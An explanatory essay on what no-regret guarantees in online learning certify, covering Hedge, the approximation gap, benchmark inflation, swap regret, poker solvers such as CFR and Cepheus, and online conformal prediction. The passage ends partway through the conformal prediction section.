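# What a no-regret guarantee certifies about a deployed AI system

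## What regret measures and what a bound on it says

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and learn from the outcome of each. In conventional machine learning, an algorithm first fits a model to a fixed set of examples, and the model is then tested and used. An online learner combines these steps. After each prediction, it finds out how well it did and adjusts before making the next one. Systems that choose which advertisement to show work this way, as do programs that learn a game by playing it repeatedly.

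The standard measure of such an algorithm is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option it could have used in every round, chosen in hindsight on the same data. A no-regret guarantee is a proof that the average regret per round shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the data. This is weaker than the name suggests, because a learner can do badly and still have no regret if every option in the comparison also does badly.

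Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging an action by how far it falls short of the best action for the actual state of the world. Savage disliked the word "regret", which seems to have come from the mathematician John Milnor, and thought it "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games and designed a randomised algorithm whose average regret tends to zero.

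### The protocol and the definitions

The learner has $k$ options, often called experts. An expert can be an action, a forecasting rule or a trained model. Each of the $T$ rounds goes as follows.

1. The learner sets probabilities $p_t(1), \dots, p_t(k)$ and draws one option $i_t$ from them.
2. The environment sets a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 for every option, without knowing the result of that draw.
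3. The learner pays $\ell_t(i_t)$ and then sees the losses of all $k$ options.

The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) \;-\; \min_{i}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

The set over which the minimum runs is the comparator class, and the minimum itself, the total loss of the best member of that class, is the benchmark. Nobody knows the benchmark until the last round is over. A learner is no-regret when

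$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{R_T}{T} \le 0$$

for every sequence of losses, with the expectation of $R_T$ in place of $R_T$ if the learner randomises. Total regret may keep growing for ever, so long as it grows more slowly than $T$, which is why papers also speak of sublinear regret. The sign is "at most zero" because regret can be negative: the learner may change options from round to round, the comparators may not, and a learner that changes at the right moments beats them all.

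Orabona opens with a guessing game that illustrates the definition. In each round the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, the environment reveals its own number, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. The comparators are the constant guesses. A good strategy is to guess the average of the numbers revealed so far. That average moves less and less with each round, so it stays close to the best constant, and the regret over $T$ rounds is at most $4 + 4\ln T$ on any sequence. For 10,000 rounds the bound is about 41 in total, or 0.004 a round.

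Now suppose the environment plays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The best constant guess is one half, which has a loss of 0.25 per round, and the learner's average loss ends up within 0.005 of that. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every round with zero loss. The guarantee still holds, even though the learner has missed the pattern.

### Hedge and its bound

Guessing the running average is an instance of a rule called follow the leader, which always does what would have worked best so far. It works in the guessing game because the guess can change in small steps. With a finite list of options, the learner has to jump from one to another, and the rule fails, as does every other deterministic rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the short proof. An environment that can predict the learner's choice assigns the full loss to that choice and no loss to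 anything else, so the learner loses every round. At least one option was chosen in at most half of the rounds, so always choosing it would have lost at most half the time, and the learner's average regret never falls below one half.

Randomisation removes the difficulty because the environment cannot target a choice that the learner has not yet drawn. The best-known randomised algorithm is Hedge (also called exponential weights). Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, derived it from an earlier rule of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth to divide resources among options with no knowledge of how they will perform. With a learning rate $\varepsilon > 0$, Hedge works as follows.

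1. Give every option the weight $w_1(i) = 1$.
2. In round $t$, draw option $i$ with probability $p_t(i) = w_t(i) / \sum_j w_t(j)$.
3. When the losses arrive, set $w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\,(1+\varepsilon)^{1-\ell_t(i)}$.

The algorithm multiplies an option's weight by $1+\varepsilon$ if the option has no loss and leaves the weight unchanged if it has the full loss, so probability gradually shifts towards the options that have lost less.

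The proof that this works is a piece of bookkeeping on the total weight. Call one minus the loss the score. Let $G$ be the learner's expected total score and $G^*$ the total score of the best option. The total weight starts at $k$. In a round where the learner's expected score is $g$, the total weight grows by a factor of at most $1 + \varepsilon g$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon g}$, so at the end it is no more than $k e^{\varepsilon G}$. It is also no less than the weight of the best option alone, which is $(1+\varepsilon)^{G^*}$. Taking logarithms of both, and using $\ln(1+\varepsilon) \ge \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$, gives

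$$G \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,G^* - \frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon}.$$

Since $G^*$ cannot exceed $T$, the expected regret is at most $\varepsilon T + (\ln k)/\varepsilon$. The first term is the price of reacting quickly to noise, the second the price of reacting slowly to evidence, and they balance at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. Dividing by $T$ yields the bound that Hartline states:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

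Orabona tunes a close variant of the update and reduces the constant from 2 to $\sqrt 2$, which makes no substantive difference. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of options.

### Distance from the best achievable loss

What someone who deploys a system wants to know is how far its loss lies from the best that anyone could achieve on the task. Write $\bar L$ for the learner's average loss, $\bar L_{C}$ for the average loss of the best comparator, and $L^*$ for the lowest average loss achievable on the real task. Adding and subtracting $\bar L_C$ gives

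$$\bar L - L^* \;=\; \underbrace{(\bar L_{C} - L^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\bar L - \bar L_{C})}_{\text{average regret}}.$$

Most of what follows about deployed systems depends on this algebra. A regret bound limits only the second term. The first depends on the choice of comparators and the data, and running more rounds does not shrink it. A learner is near-optimal only when both terms are small.

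Statisticians have long divided a fitted model's error in the same way, into estimation error, which comes from having too little data to find the best model in a given family, and approximation error, which comes from the family itself. In a foreword to Orabona's book, the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes regret as the online counterpart of estimation error. A small estimation error for a family of straight lines does not show that the data lie on a line, and a small regret likewise does not show that the best strategy in the comparison class performs well.

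The value of $L^*$ has to come from outside the theory. For some tasks it is clearly zero or close to it, because a careful person gets nearly every case right. For others, such as forecasting a noisy quantity, even the best method incurs some loss.

### A content filter with ten experts

Suppose a platform runs ten filters that each label every post acceptable or abusive, and uses Hedge to choose which filter's verdict to act on. A reviewer later supplies the correct label for every post, so the platform can score all ten verdicts. The loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. With $k = 10$ and $T = 10{,}000$ posts, the bound on average regret is $2\sqrt{(\ln 10)/10{,}000}$, or about 0.030. In expectation, the platform therefore makes at most about 303 more mistakes than the best of the ten filters.

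If that best filter errs on 40% of posts, the guarantee is an error rate of at most about 43%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Over a million posts, the regret bound falls to 0.003 and the guarantee improves to 40.3%. More data can only bring it closer to the poor filter's 40%. The learner may do much better if the filters fail at different times and the weights follow the changes, but the bound does not guarantee this.

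In the extreme case, every post in the stream is a new kind of abuse, perhaps written in slang that the filters' makers had never seen, and all ten filters pass every post. Each filter then makes 10,000 mistakes, and so does the learner, so the regret is zero. The approximation gap is 1, its maximum, because a person who knew the slang would have caught every post.

A mixed stream is more realistic and in one way more troubling, because an operator who used regret to monitor the system's health would see no change when the new abuse began. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 posts are of the new kind. The learner and every comparator get all 500 wrong, so these mistakes cancel in the subtraction, and regret is the same as if the posts had never arrived.

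The bound also doesn't limit which cases the learner's extra mistakes fall on, because it covers only their sum. All 303 could be on threats of violence. When a single mistake does irreversible harm, a small average offers little reassurance.

The 0.030 also depends on the platform seeing how all ten filters do on every post. If running them all costs too much, the platform may run only the one it has drawn and learn only how that one did. The literature calls this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, where a gambler learns only about the arm he pulls. The usual remedy is to divide the observed score by the probability of having drawn that filter, which gives rarely drawn filters more weight and makes every estimate right on average. The best bound that Hartline reports for this approach is $2.63\sqrt{(k \ln k)/T}$, about 0.126 here, or about four times the figure for full feedback. Cesa-Bianchi's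 foreword mentions a harder case, a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails it lets through. A platform that never reviews what it blocks has the same problem, and neither bound applies to it without modification.

### Benchmark inflation

Comparing the learner with more than ten filters sets a higher standard, since the best filter in a larger set may have a lower loss. The penalty for adding filters grows only logarithmically with their number, which Orabona singles out as the important feature of the result. Over 10,000 posts, adding filters looks promising at first.

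| Comparators ($k$) | $\ln k$ | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.074 |
| $2^{100}$ | 69 | 0.167 |
| $2^{1{,}000}$ | 693 | 0.527 |
| $2^{10{,}000}$ | 6,931 | 1.665 |

Going from ten filters to a million multiplies the regret bound by less than two and a half. If the best of the million errs on only 5% of posts, the certified error rate drops from 43% to about 12%. That is a real gain for a platform that can afford to run a million filters, but it depends on the added filters being different in kind. A million variants of the same ten ideas would raise the regret bound and leave the approximation gap unchanged.

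The last row of the table takes the repair to its limit by making all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible labellings of the 10,000 posts comparators. One of these labellings is correct on every post, so the benchmark is zero mistakes and the approximation gap is zero. But the bound on average regret is now 1.665, and average loss cannot exceed 1, so even a filter that is wrong about every post satisfies the guarantee.

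Benchmark inflation is a fair name for strengthening the benchmark until the provable bound on regret excludes nothing, even as the guarantee sounds better. This moves all the difficulty from the benchmark's own loss, which nobody had bounded, to the regret, which the theorem was supposed to bound but no longer usefully does.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best changing sequence of labels. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the correct label of each post. Any learner is then wrong with probability one half in every round, so its expected number of mistakes is $T/2$, or 5,000 when $T = 10{,}000$. The best labelling in hindsight makes no mistakes, so the learner's expected regret is also $T/2$. Since this is an average over coin sequences, at least one sequence gives the learner a regret of $T/2$ or more.

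Suppose the smaller class consists of ten filters that guess independently of the same coin-toss labels. Each will make about 5,000 mistakes, with a standard deviation of 50, and the luckiest will make about 4,923. The learner's expected regret against them is about 77 mistakes, or 0.008 a post. The learner looks excellent against this benchmark and hopeless against the larger class, though no method can expect to make fewer than 5,000 mistakes on coin tosses. Regret can therefore be large because the benchmark is inflated, or small because the benchmark is weak, whatever the quality of the learner.

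The comparator can also be a sequence of filters that changes to a limited extent, which falls between one fixed filter and a free choice at every post. Researchers call regret against a changing sequence of comparators dynamic regret. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) notes that in the worst case no algorithm can make dynamic regret sublinear without some restriction on how the comparators or the losses vary. The most common restriction is on path length, the total distance the comparator moves over the rounds. Orabona shows how to achieve sublinear dynamic regret against every sequence whose path length grows more slowly than $T$.

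With the ten filters, there are about $5 \times 10^{23}$ schedules that use one filter at a time and change filter exactly five times in 10,000 posts. Treating each schedule as an expert gives a bound of 0.148, which is about five times the bound for a single fixed filter but still worth having if the best filter in January is useless by June. In this sense, a changing comparator is a fixed comparator in a larger class, and letting it change more often always loosens the bound. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves a precise version of this equivalence for linear losses, along with lower bounds that show a trade-off between the penalties for a variable comparator and for variable losses.

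The competitive ratio, the usual measure in the study of online algorithms outside machine learning, keeps the strong benchmark but relaxes the comparison from a difference to a multiple. It is the smallest factor $\rho$ for which the algorithm's cost never exceeds $\rho$ times the cost of the best changing sequence, up to a constant. A ratio of 2 is an excellent guarantee if the best sequence costs little, but if the best sequence errs on 40% of cases, it permits errors on 80%. In the coin example, where the best sequence costs nothing, no finite ratio is achievable. In *A Tale of Two Metrics*, Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015) explain that low regret shows a controller is no riskier than a static setting, while a low competitive ratio shows it is nearly as good as the best dynamic one. They also prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear regret and a constant ratio in problems where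 changing one's action adds a cost, such as powering servers up and down in a data centre. In some other problems, both guarantees are possible. Harada, Kawase and Sumita (2026), in *Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment*, study when a computer should confirm the receipt of data packets. They construct an algorithm whose cost stays within a factor just above 2 of the optimum and whose regret against the best of $k$ given algorithms is sublinear. There are also problems where only the ratio guarantee is achievable. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, considers options that give more reward the more often they are used, and shows that a learner can be halfway through before it can tell a good option from a mediocre one, by which time it has lost a fixed fraction of the achievable reward.

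### Swap regret

There is a different way to strengthen the comparison, which leaves the ten filters alone and asks more searching questions about how the learner used them. Ordinary regret, also called external or best-in-hindsight regret, compares the learner with one option used throughout. Swap regret compares it with every rule $f$ that replaces each option by another wherever the learner used it:

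$$\text{SwapRegret}_T \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i) \;-\; \min_{f}\, \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_t(i)\,\ell_t\big(f(i)\big),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions from the $k$ options to themselves. A function that sends every option to the same place gives back external regret (in expectation), so swap regret is always at least as large.

External regret and swap regret can differ widely. Suppose half of the 10,000 posts are images and half are text, and the learner uses filter A on the images and filter B on the text. A is wrong on 2,500 of the images and on all of the text. B is wrong on all of the images and none of the text. A third filter, C, is right on every image and wrong on all of the text. The learner makes 2,500 mistakes and the best single filter makes 5,000, so external regret is −2,500. But swap regret is 2,500, because replacing A with C wherever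 the learner used A would have removed every mistake.

Hartline describes a construction, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, that uses Hedge to build an algorithm with vanishing swap regret. It runs $k$ copies of Hedge, one for each option. In every round each copy produces a probability distribution over the options, and these $k$ distributions form the rows of a matrix. The learner plays the matrix's stationary distribution, so drawing an option directly gives the same probabilities as first drawing a copy and then drawing an option from that copy's distribution. Each copy then receives the round's losses scaled by the probability of its own option. In effect, copy A covers the occasions on which the learner would have used A, and its external regret on those occasions is the gain the learner missed by not swapping A for something else. The sum of these regrets over the copies is the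 swap regret. A refined analysis bounds the average swap regret at $2\sqrt{(k \ln k)/T}$, or 0.096 for the ten filters.

The distinction matters a good deal when other parties in the environment can exploit patterns in a learner's choices, but it does not reduce the approximation gap. When all ten filters miss the new abuse, every replacement rule misses it too, so swap regret is zero, as are the other kinds of regret.

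### What holds on any data

A regret bound is worth proving despite all it leaves out, because it does not assume that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Most guarantees in statistics do, and they lapse when that stops being true. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, stress that guarantees of this type apply to any individual sequence of data points, however arbitrary, and so cover both drifting data and deliberate attack. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, state a similar guarantee for repeated games, that the algorithm does nearly as well against any opponent as the best fixed action in hindsight. The 0.030 bound therefore still holds when people who post abuse change their spelling in response to a filter, as they do in practice.

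A regret bound doesn't assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, but little is lost by using one if they do. A standard conversion then turns the bound into an ordinary statistical guarantee about performance on fresh data from the same source.

The remaining conditions concern the set-up, not the data. The losses must lie in a known range, and the learner must observe them. The loss must also measure what the operator cares about, and Angelopoulos and colleagues remark that the connection between low regret and other goals, such as freedom from bias, is not always apparent. Finally, the standard model assumes that a choice affects only the loss in its own round. When the data depend on the learner's earlier choices, external regret still evaluates each comparator on the data that those choices produced. Policy regret instead uses the loss a fixed policy would have incurred if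 the environment had responded to that policy, and it can be large even when external regret is zero.

A regret bound holds on every possible sequence without assumptions about the data. Those sequences include ones where every filter fails, so the bound can only limit error relative to the comparators. An absolute bound requires a premise about how well some comparator performs, and that premise usually involves the data. Suppose an engineer has a sound argument that one of the ten filters, a slow and conservative one, errs on at most 1% of the posts the platform will receive. Then the platform's expected error rate over 10,000 posts is at most about 4%, even if the other nine filters are worthless and nobody knows in advance which is which. Three of those percentage points come from Hedge's guarantee and hold unconditionally, while the fourth depends on the engineer's argument.

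## Poker programs, where low regret does mean near-optimal play

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, a theorem guarantees that one of the comparators performs well, which a regret bound alone does not. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value $V$. The first player has a strategy, usually a randomised one, that earns at least $V$ on average against any opponent, and the second player has a strategy that limits the first player's average winnings to at most $V$. Together, these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Near-optimal play here therefore means earning almost $V$ on average, even against the strongest possible opponent.

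### From two regrets to an equilibrium

Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies $x$ and $y$. The second player receives $-u(x,y)$. Over $T$ rounds they use $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and $y_1,\dots,y_T$, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and the first player's average payoff is $\bar u$.

Expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so a fixed strategy earns the same against the sequence $y_1,\dots,y_T$ as it does against the average $\bar y$. With payoffs in place of losses, the two average regrets are therefore

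$$e_1 = \max_x u(x,\bar y) - \bar u, \qquad e_2 = \bar u - \min_y u(\bar x, y).$$

Adding them cancels $\bar u$:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) - \min_y u(\bar x,y) = e_1 + e_2.$$

The payoff $u(\bar x,\bar y)$ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than $e_1+e_2$ by switching from their average strategy while the other keeps theirs. The averages therefore form an equilibrium to within $e_1+e_2$. Since the first term is at least $V$, the strategy $\bar x$ earns at least $V-(e_1+e_2)$ against any opponent. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) calls this a folk theorem.

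For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so $V=0$. In ten rounds, the first player chooses rock four times and paper and scissors three times each, while the second chooses paper four times and rock and scissors three times each. Suppose the first player wins three rounds and loses four, for an average of −0.1. Playing scissors every round would have averaged 0.1, so $e_1=0.2$. The second player averaged 0.1, the same as playing paper every round would have, so $e_2=0$. The theorem allows an error of $e_1+e_2=0.2$, but the first player's 40/30/30 mix loses at most 0.1 a round on average, against an opponent who always plays paper. If the same choices had been paired differently, the first player might have won five rounds and lost three. The regrets would then be −0.1 and 0.3, which still add up to 0.2.

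The argument works only if the game is zero-sum, both players have low regret, the comparator class contains every strategy of the real game, and the deployed strategy is the average one.

The same game shows why the opponent's regret matters. If the second player always plays rock, a no-regret learner moves to paper, wins nearly every round and has almost no regret. Its average strategy is then nearly all paper, which loses nearly every round to scissors. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a near-optimal average strategy only when both players have low regret, because the second player's regret is 2 a round. A player who keeps learning doesn't need the opponent to have low regret, since $\bar u \ge V - e_1$ whatever the opponent does. The opponent's regret in training matters when training stops and the program plays a fixed strategy against someone new.

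Averaging matters too. Suppose both players repeatedly play rock, then paper, then scissors. Every round is a tie, and any fixed action would also have averaged zero, so neither player has any regret. Each player's average strategy is optimal, since it plays each action a third of the time. But a program that kept only its latest strategy would always play the same action and lose every round to an opponent who noticed.

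### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A fixed strategy in poker is a complete plan for every hand and every sequence of bets. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic plans (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). Hedge's bound would remain manageable, because it depends on the number of plans only through its logarithm, which is about 198, but no computer could store a weight for every plan.

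In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved this with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR runs a small learner at each information set, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart because they differ only in hidden cards. The program plays against itself as follows.

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions at every information set.
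2. At each information set, compute what each action would earn on average if the player took it there and both sides then followed their current strategies.
3. Subtract what the current mix of actions earns there. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this information set if the player steered towards it. Add the result to the action's running regret.
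4. In the next iteration, choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or uniformly if no action has one.
5. After the last iteration, output the average strategy, weighting each iteration's choices at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching it.

The weighting in step 3 makes the regret "counterfactual": an information set counts even if the player's current strategy avoids it. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. If payoffs span a range $\Delta$, the player has $|\mathcal I|$ information sets and no set offers more than $|A|$ actions, the average regret after $T$ iterations is at most

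$$\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I|\,\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}.$$

This covers every complete plan, although the program stores only one number per action at each information set, plus the average strategy.

### Cepheus and the measured error

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It has $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets, or $1.38\times10^{13}$ after removing symmetries. Researchers measure a strategy by its exploitability, which is how far it falls short of the value of the game against its worst-case opponent. They usually express this in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. Folding every hand has an exploitability of 750.

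In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved this game. Cepheus used CFR+, a variant that resets negative regrets to zero so an action can be used again as soon as it starts doing well. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computation, its exploitability was 0.986. They had set a threshold of 1, reasoning that a perfect adversary playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day for seventy years, could not reliably distinguish a strategy below that threshold from an exact solution.

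The figure of 0.986 came from computing the best response to the finished strategy across the whole game. Regret theory justified the method, but certifying the result took this measurement because the general regret bound was too loose. With Cepheus's number of information sets and iterations, the theorem that Tammelin and colleagues prove for CFR+ permits an error more than a trillion times the largest possible swing in a hand. The team also departed from the rule about averages. They computed an average strategy but discarded it because they measured it as more exploitable than the current one. Tammelin and colleagues observe that the current strategy of CFR+ converges in practice, while that of ordinary CFR does not.

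Matches are a poor substitute for that measurement. Bowling and colleagues tested older programs against both a best response and Cepheus, with results in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 did better than its 2007 predecessor against Cepheus and much worse against an opponent designed to beat it.

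### Low regret in a simplified game

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, so the game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Programs for it have usually solved a smaller game that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, they treat each real situation as the nearest one in the smaller game.

Suppose a designer simplifies rock-paper-scissors by leaving out paper. Rock now ties or wins every time, so the program and its training opponent both settle on it, and their regrets fall to zero. In the real game, the program loses every round to an opponent who plays paper. It loses because the training opponent lacked paper, not because the program itself did. The training opponent had no regret only because paper was not among its comparators. Zinkevich and colleagues gave the same warning about their first poker programs. Their largest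 had an exploitability of only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand inside its simplified game, but that figure did not limit how much an opponent outside that game could win.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how exploitable no-limit poker programs were. The game is too big for anyone to compute an exact best response, so they built an approximate one, called local best response. It has access to the program's strategy and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody bets again. Because this is a legal way to play, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

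Every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. The top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 24 of one another. Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that such losses come more from grouping hands than from translation, the cause given in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Local best response won 4,789 from Hyperborean 2014 using only bets that the program's small game included, and it won no more with 56 bet sizes. Translation did cause the losses of another program, which distinguished every hand but allowed only four betting actions. An exact best response limited to those four actions won 90 from it, while local best response won 2,403 once it could use other bet sizes.

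Libratus also starts from a simplified game. In 2017 it defeated four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. It has three modules: a precomputed solution to the small game, used as a blueprint; a solver that works out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game being played; and a self-improvement module (Brown and Sandholm 2017, *Libratus*). The solver brings the program's calculations closer to the real game, where the older programs failed. The match is strong evidence of skill against people, but it does not bound what a worst-case opponent could win.

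*DeepStack (2017)* reports on another program that computes its strategy during play. Local best response failed to exploit it, losing more than 350 per hand. This is encouraging but weak evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit, because local best response can also lose to an exploitable program. In Lisý and Bowling's tests, it lost 536 to the four-action program when limited to that program's own bets, while an exact best response using those bets won 90. *Approximate exploitability (2020)* adds that local best response's results vary dramatically with the bet sizes it may use.

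### Games with other pay-offs or more players

In the proof, $\bar u$ cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games it does not cancel when the regrets are added, and vanishing regret for every player guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions in which no player would do better on average by switching to one fixed action while the others played as before.

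That condition can hold while everyone plays badly. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) constructs a game in which two players want to match, with actions A and B and an inferior copy of each. Suppose a match scores 1, a mismatch scores 0, and using a copy subtracts 0.4 from the player's score. Each copy is strictly dominated, meaning that the original scores higher whatever the other player does. Suppose also that both players use the copy of A in half the rounds and both use the copy of B in the rest. Each averages 0.6 per round. Always playing A would average only 0.5, because it would match half the time, so both players have negative regret even though they use only dominated actions. Their swap regret is positive, because replacing each copy with its original would raise the average to 1. As Hartline explains, vanishing swap regret leads to the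 smaller set of correlated equilibria, which exclude dominated actions.

Some algorithms can do better than the no-regret guarantee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret methods stops using strictly dominated actions in two-player games, and CFR eliminates them in every finite game. But avoiding dominated actions is much weaker than playing near-optimally. In markets, coarse correlated equilibria can include prices above the competitive level.

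Keeping the game zero-sum does not help once there are three players, because any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no decisions and pays or collects the difference. An equilibrium is also less useful with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate this with a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be far from one another. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a place from a different arrangement, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

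Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus used a form of CFR to learn six-player no-limit hold'em in eight days of self-play on one 64-core server, and it defeated elite professionals. CFR still guarantees vanishing regret in such a game, but no theorem uses this guarantee to bound how much Pluribus could lose. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this, and their goal was to beat strong human players consistently rather than to find an equilibrium. The evidence for Pluribus is therefore its record, which covers only the opponents it played.

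### Choosing a safe comparator

Even where equilibrium play carries a guarantee, it can fail to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every round. A learner can move towards paper, but the opponent may then switch to scissors. Even if the opponent keeps switching, Hedge's total shortfall against any fixed strategy grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, and the same bound applies to the equilibrium mix as to every other fixed strategy.

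*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that takes one comparator, a designated safe strategy, as an input. It plays the safe strategy with probability $1-\alpha$ and follows Hedge otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ starts at one divided by a regret budget and roughly doubles, up to 1, each time the safe strategy falls behind the best alternative by more than twice the budget. If Hedge's regret exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises the budget and starts again from a small $\alpha$.

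The gains from earlier phases offset losses in the next. In phase $k$ the learner loses less than $2^{k-1}$ relative to the safe strategy, and if it leaves the phase with a higher $\alpha$, it has gained at least $2^{k-1}-2$. After $k$ completed phases it has gained at least $2^k-1-2k$, so a loss of up to $2^k$ in the next phase leaves it at most $2k+1$ behind. The number of phases between restarts and the number of restarts both grow logarithmically, so total regret against the safe strategy is of order $\log^2 T$ on any data.

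Regret against the best of $A$ options is of order $\sqrt{T\log A}\,\log^2 T$, provided that the environment does not react too strongly to the learner's past choices. The extra $\log^2 T$ factor greatly weakens the guarantee. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for ten options would exceed 10,000 after 10,000 rounds and so rule nothing out. After a million rounds, it would still allow an average regret of about 0.29. Actual performance can be better than the bound. On daily S&P 500 data from 2015 to 2024, Hu and colleagues found that COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to a fund that tracks the index, while ordinary Hedge fell well behind it. The algorithm needs the result that every option would have produced, which a poker player cannot see when the opponent's cards stay hidden.

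The guarantee does not show that the designated strategy is a good one. If it is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, von Neumann's theorem ensures that it earns at least the game's value $V$, and the learner's total shortfall below that level grows only as $\log^2 T$. If it is the conservative content filter, the learner's record stays close to the filter's, even if the filter performs badly.

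## Prediction sets that have low regret and miss their promised coverage

A poker program's loss is money, so a bound on its regret concerns what its owner cares about. In online conformal prediction, the loss doesn't directly measure the operator's goal. The method adds a learner to a forecasting model to turn each forecast into a range of plausible answers, called a prediction set. A hospital might get "between two and nine days" as the forecast of a patient's stay. The operator promises that the true answer will fall inside the set at a chosen rate $q$, such as 90%. The rate actually achieved is the coverage. The learner's regret is calculated from its loss rather than from coverage, and it can vanish while coverage is zero.

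A score $s_t$ measures how far the truth in round $t$ lay from the model's forecast, for instance in days. Before the truth arrives, the learner sets the width of the prediction set by picking a threshold $b_t$. The set contains every answer whose score would be at most $b_t$, so it covers the truth exactly when $b_t \ge s_t$. If all cases come from one unchanging source, roughly the 90th percentile of past scores works as the threshold. When the source drifts, that percentile goes out of date, and the learner has to keep adjusting the threshold.

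### Pinball loss and adaptive conformal inference

The usual loss for this task is the pinball loss:

$$\ell_t(b) = \begin{cases} q\,(s_t - b) & \text{if } b < s_t,\\ (1-q)\,(b - s_t) & \text{if } b \ge s_t.\end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.9$, a threshold that is too low incurs nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Regret is measured against the best fixed threshold, which this imbalance puts at the 90th percentile of the scores, so about 90% of them are at or below it. The loss is a stand-in for coverage, and *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) states that it "is not our true objective".

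Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known online method. Their version adjusts the nominal miss rate at which the system reads a threshold off recent scores. Later work often adjusts the threshold directly, which is easier to follow. With a step size $\eta$:

1. If the set missed the truth, raise the threshold by $\eta q$.
2. If the set covered it, lower the threshold by $\eta(1-q)$.

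This is gradient descent on the pinball loss, whose slope is $-q$ after a miss and $1-q$ after a success. The coverage guarantee follows from adding up the moves. After $T$ rounds,

$$b_{T+1} - b_1 = \eta\,\big(\text{misses} - (1-q)T\big).$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, because the update lowers a threshold above 1, which always covers, and raises one below 0, which always misses. The number of misses therefore stays within $(1+\eta)/\eta$ of its target on any data, and the proof does not use regret. For $\eta = 0.05$ that is 21 misses, or 0.2 percentage points over 10,000 rounds.

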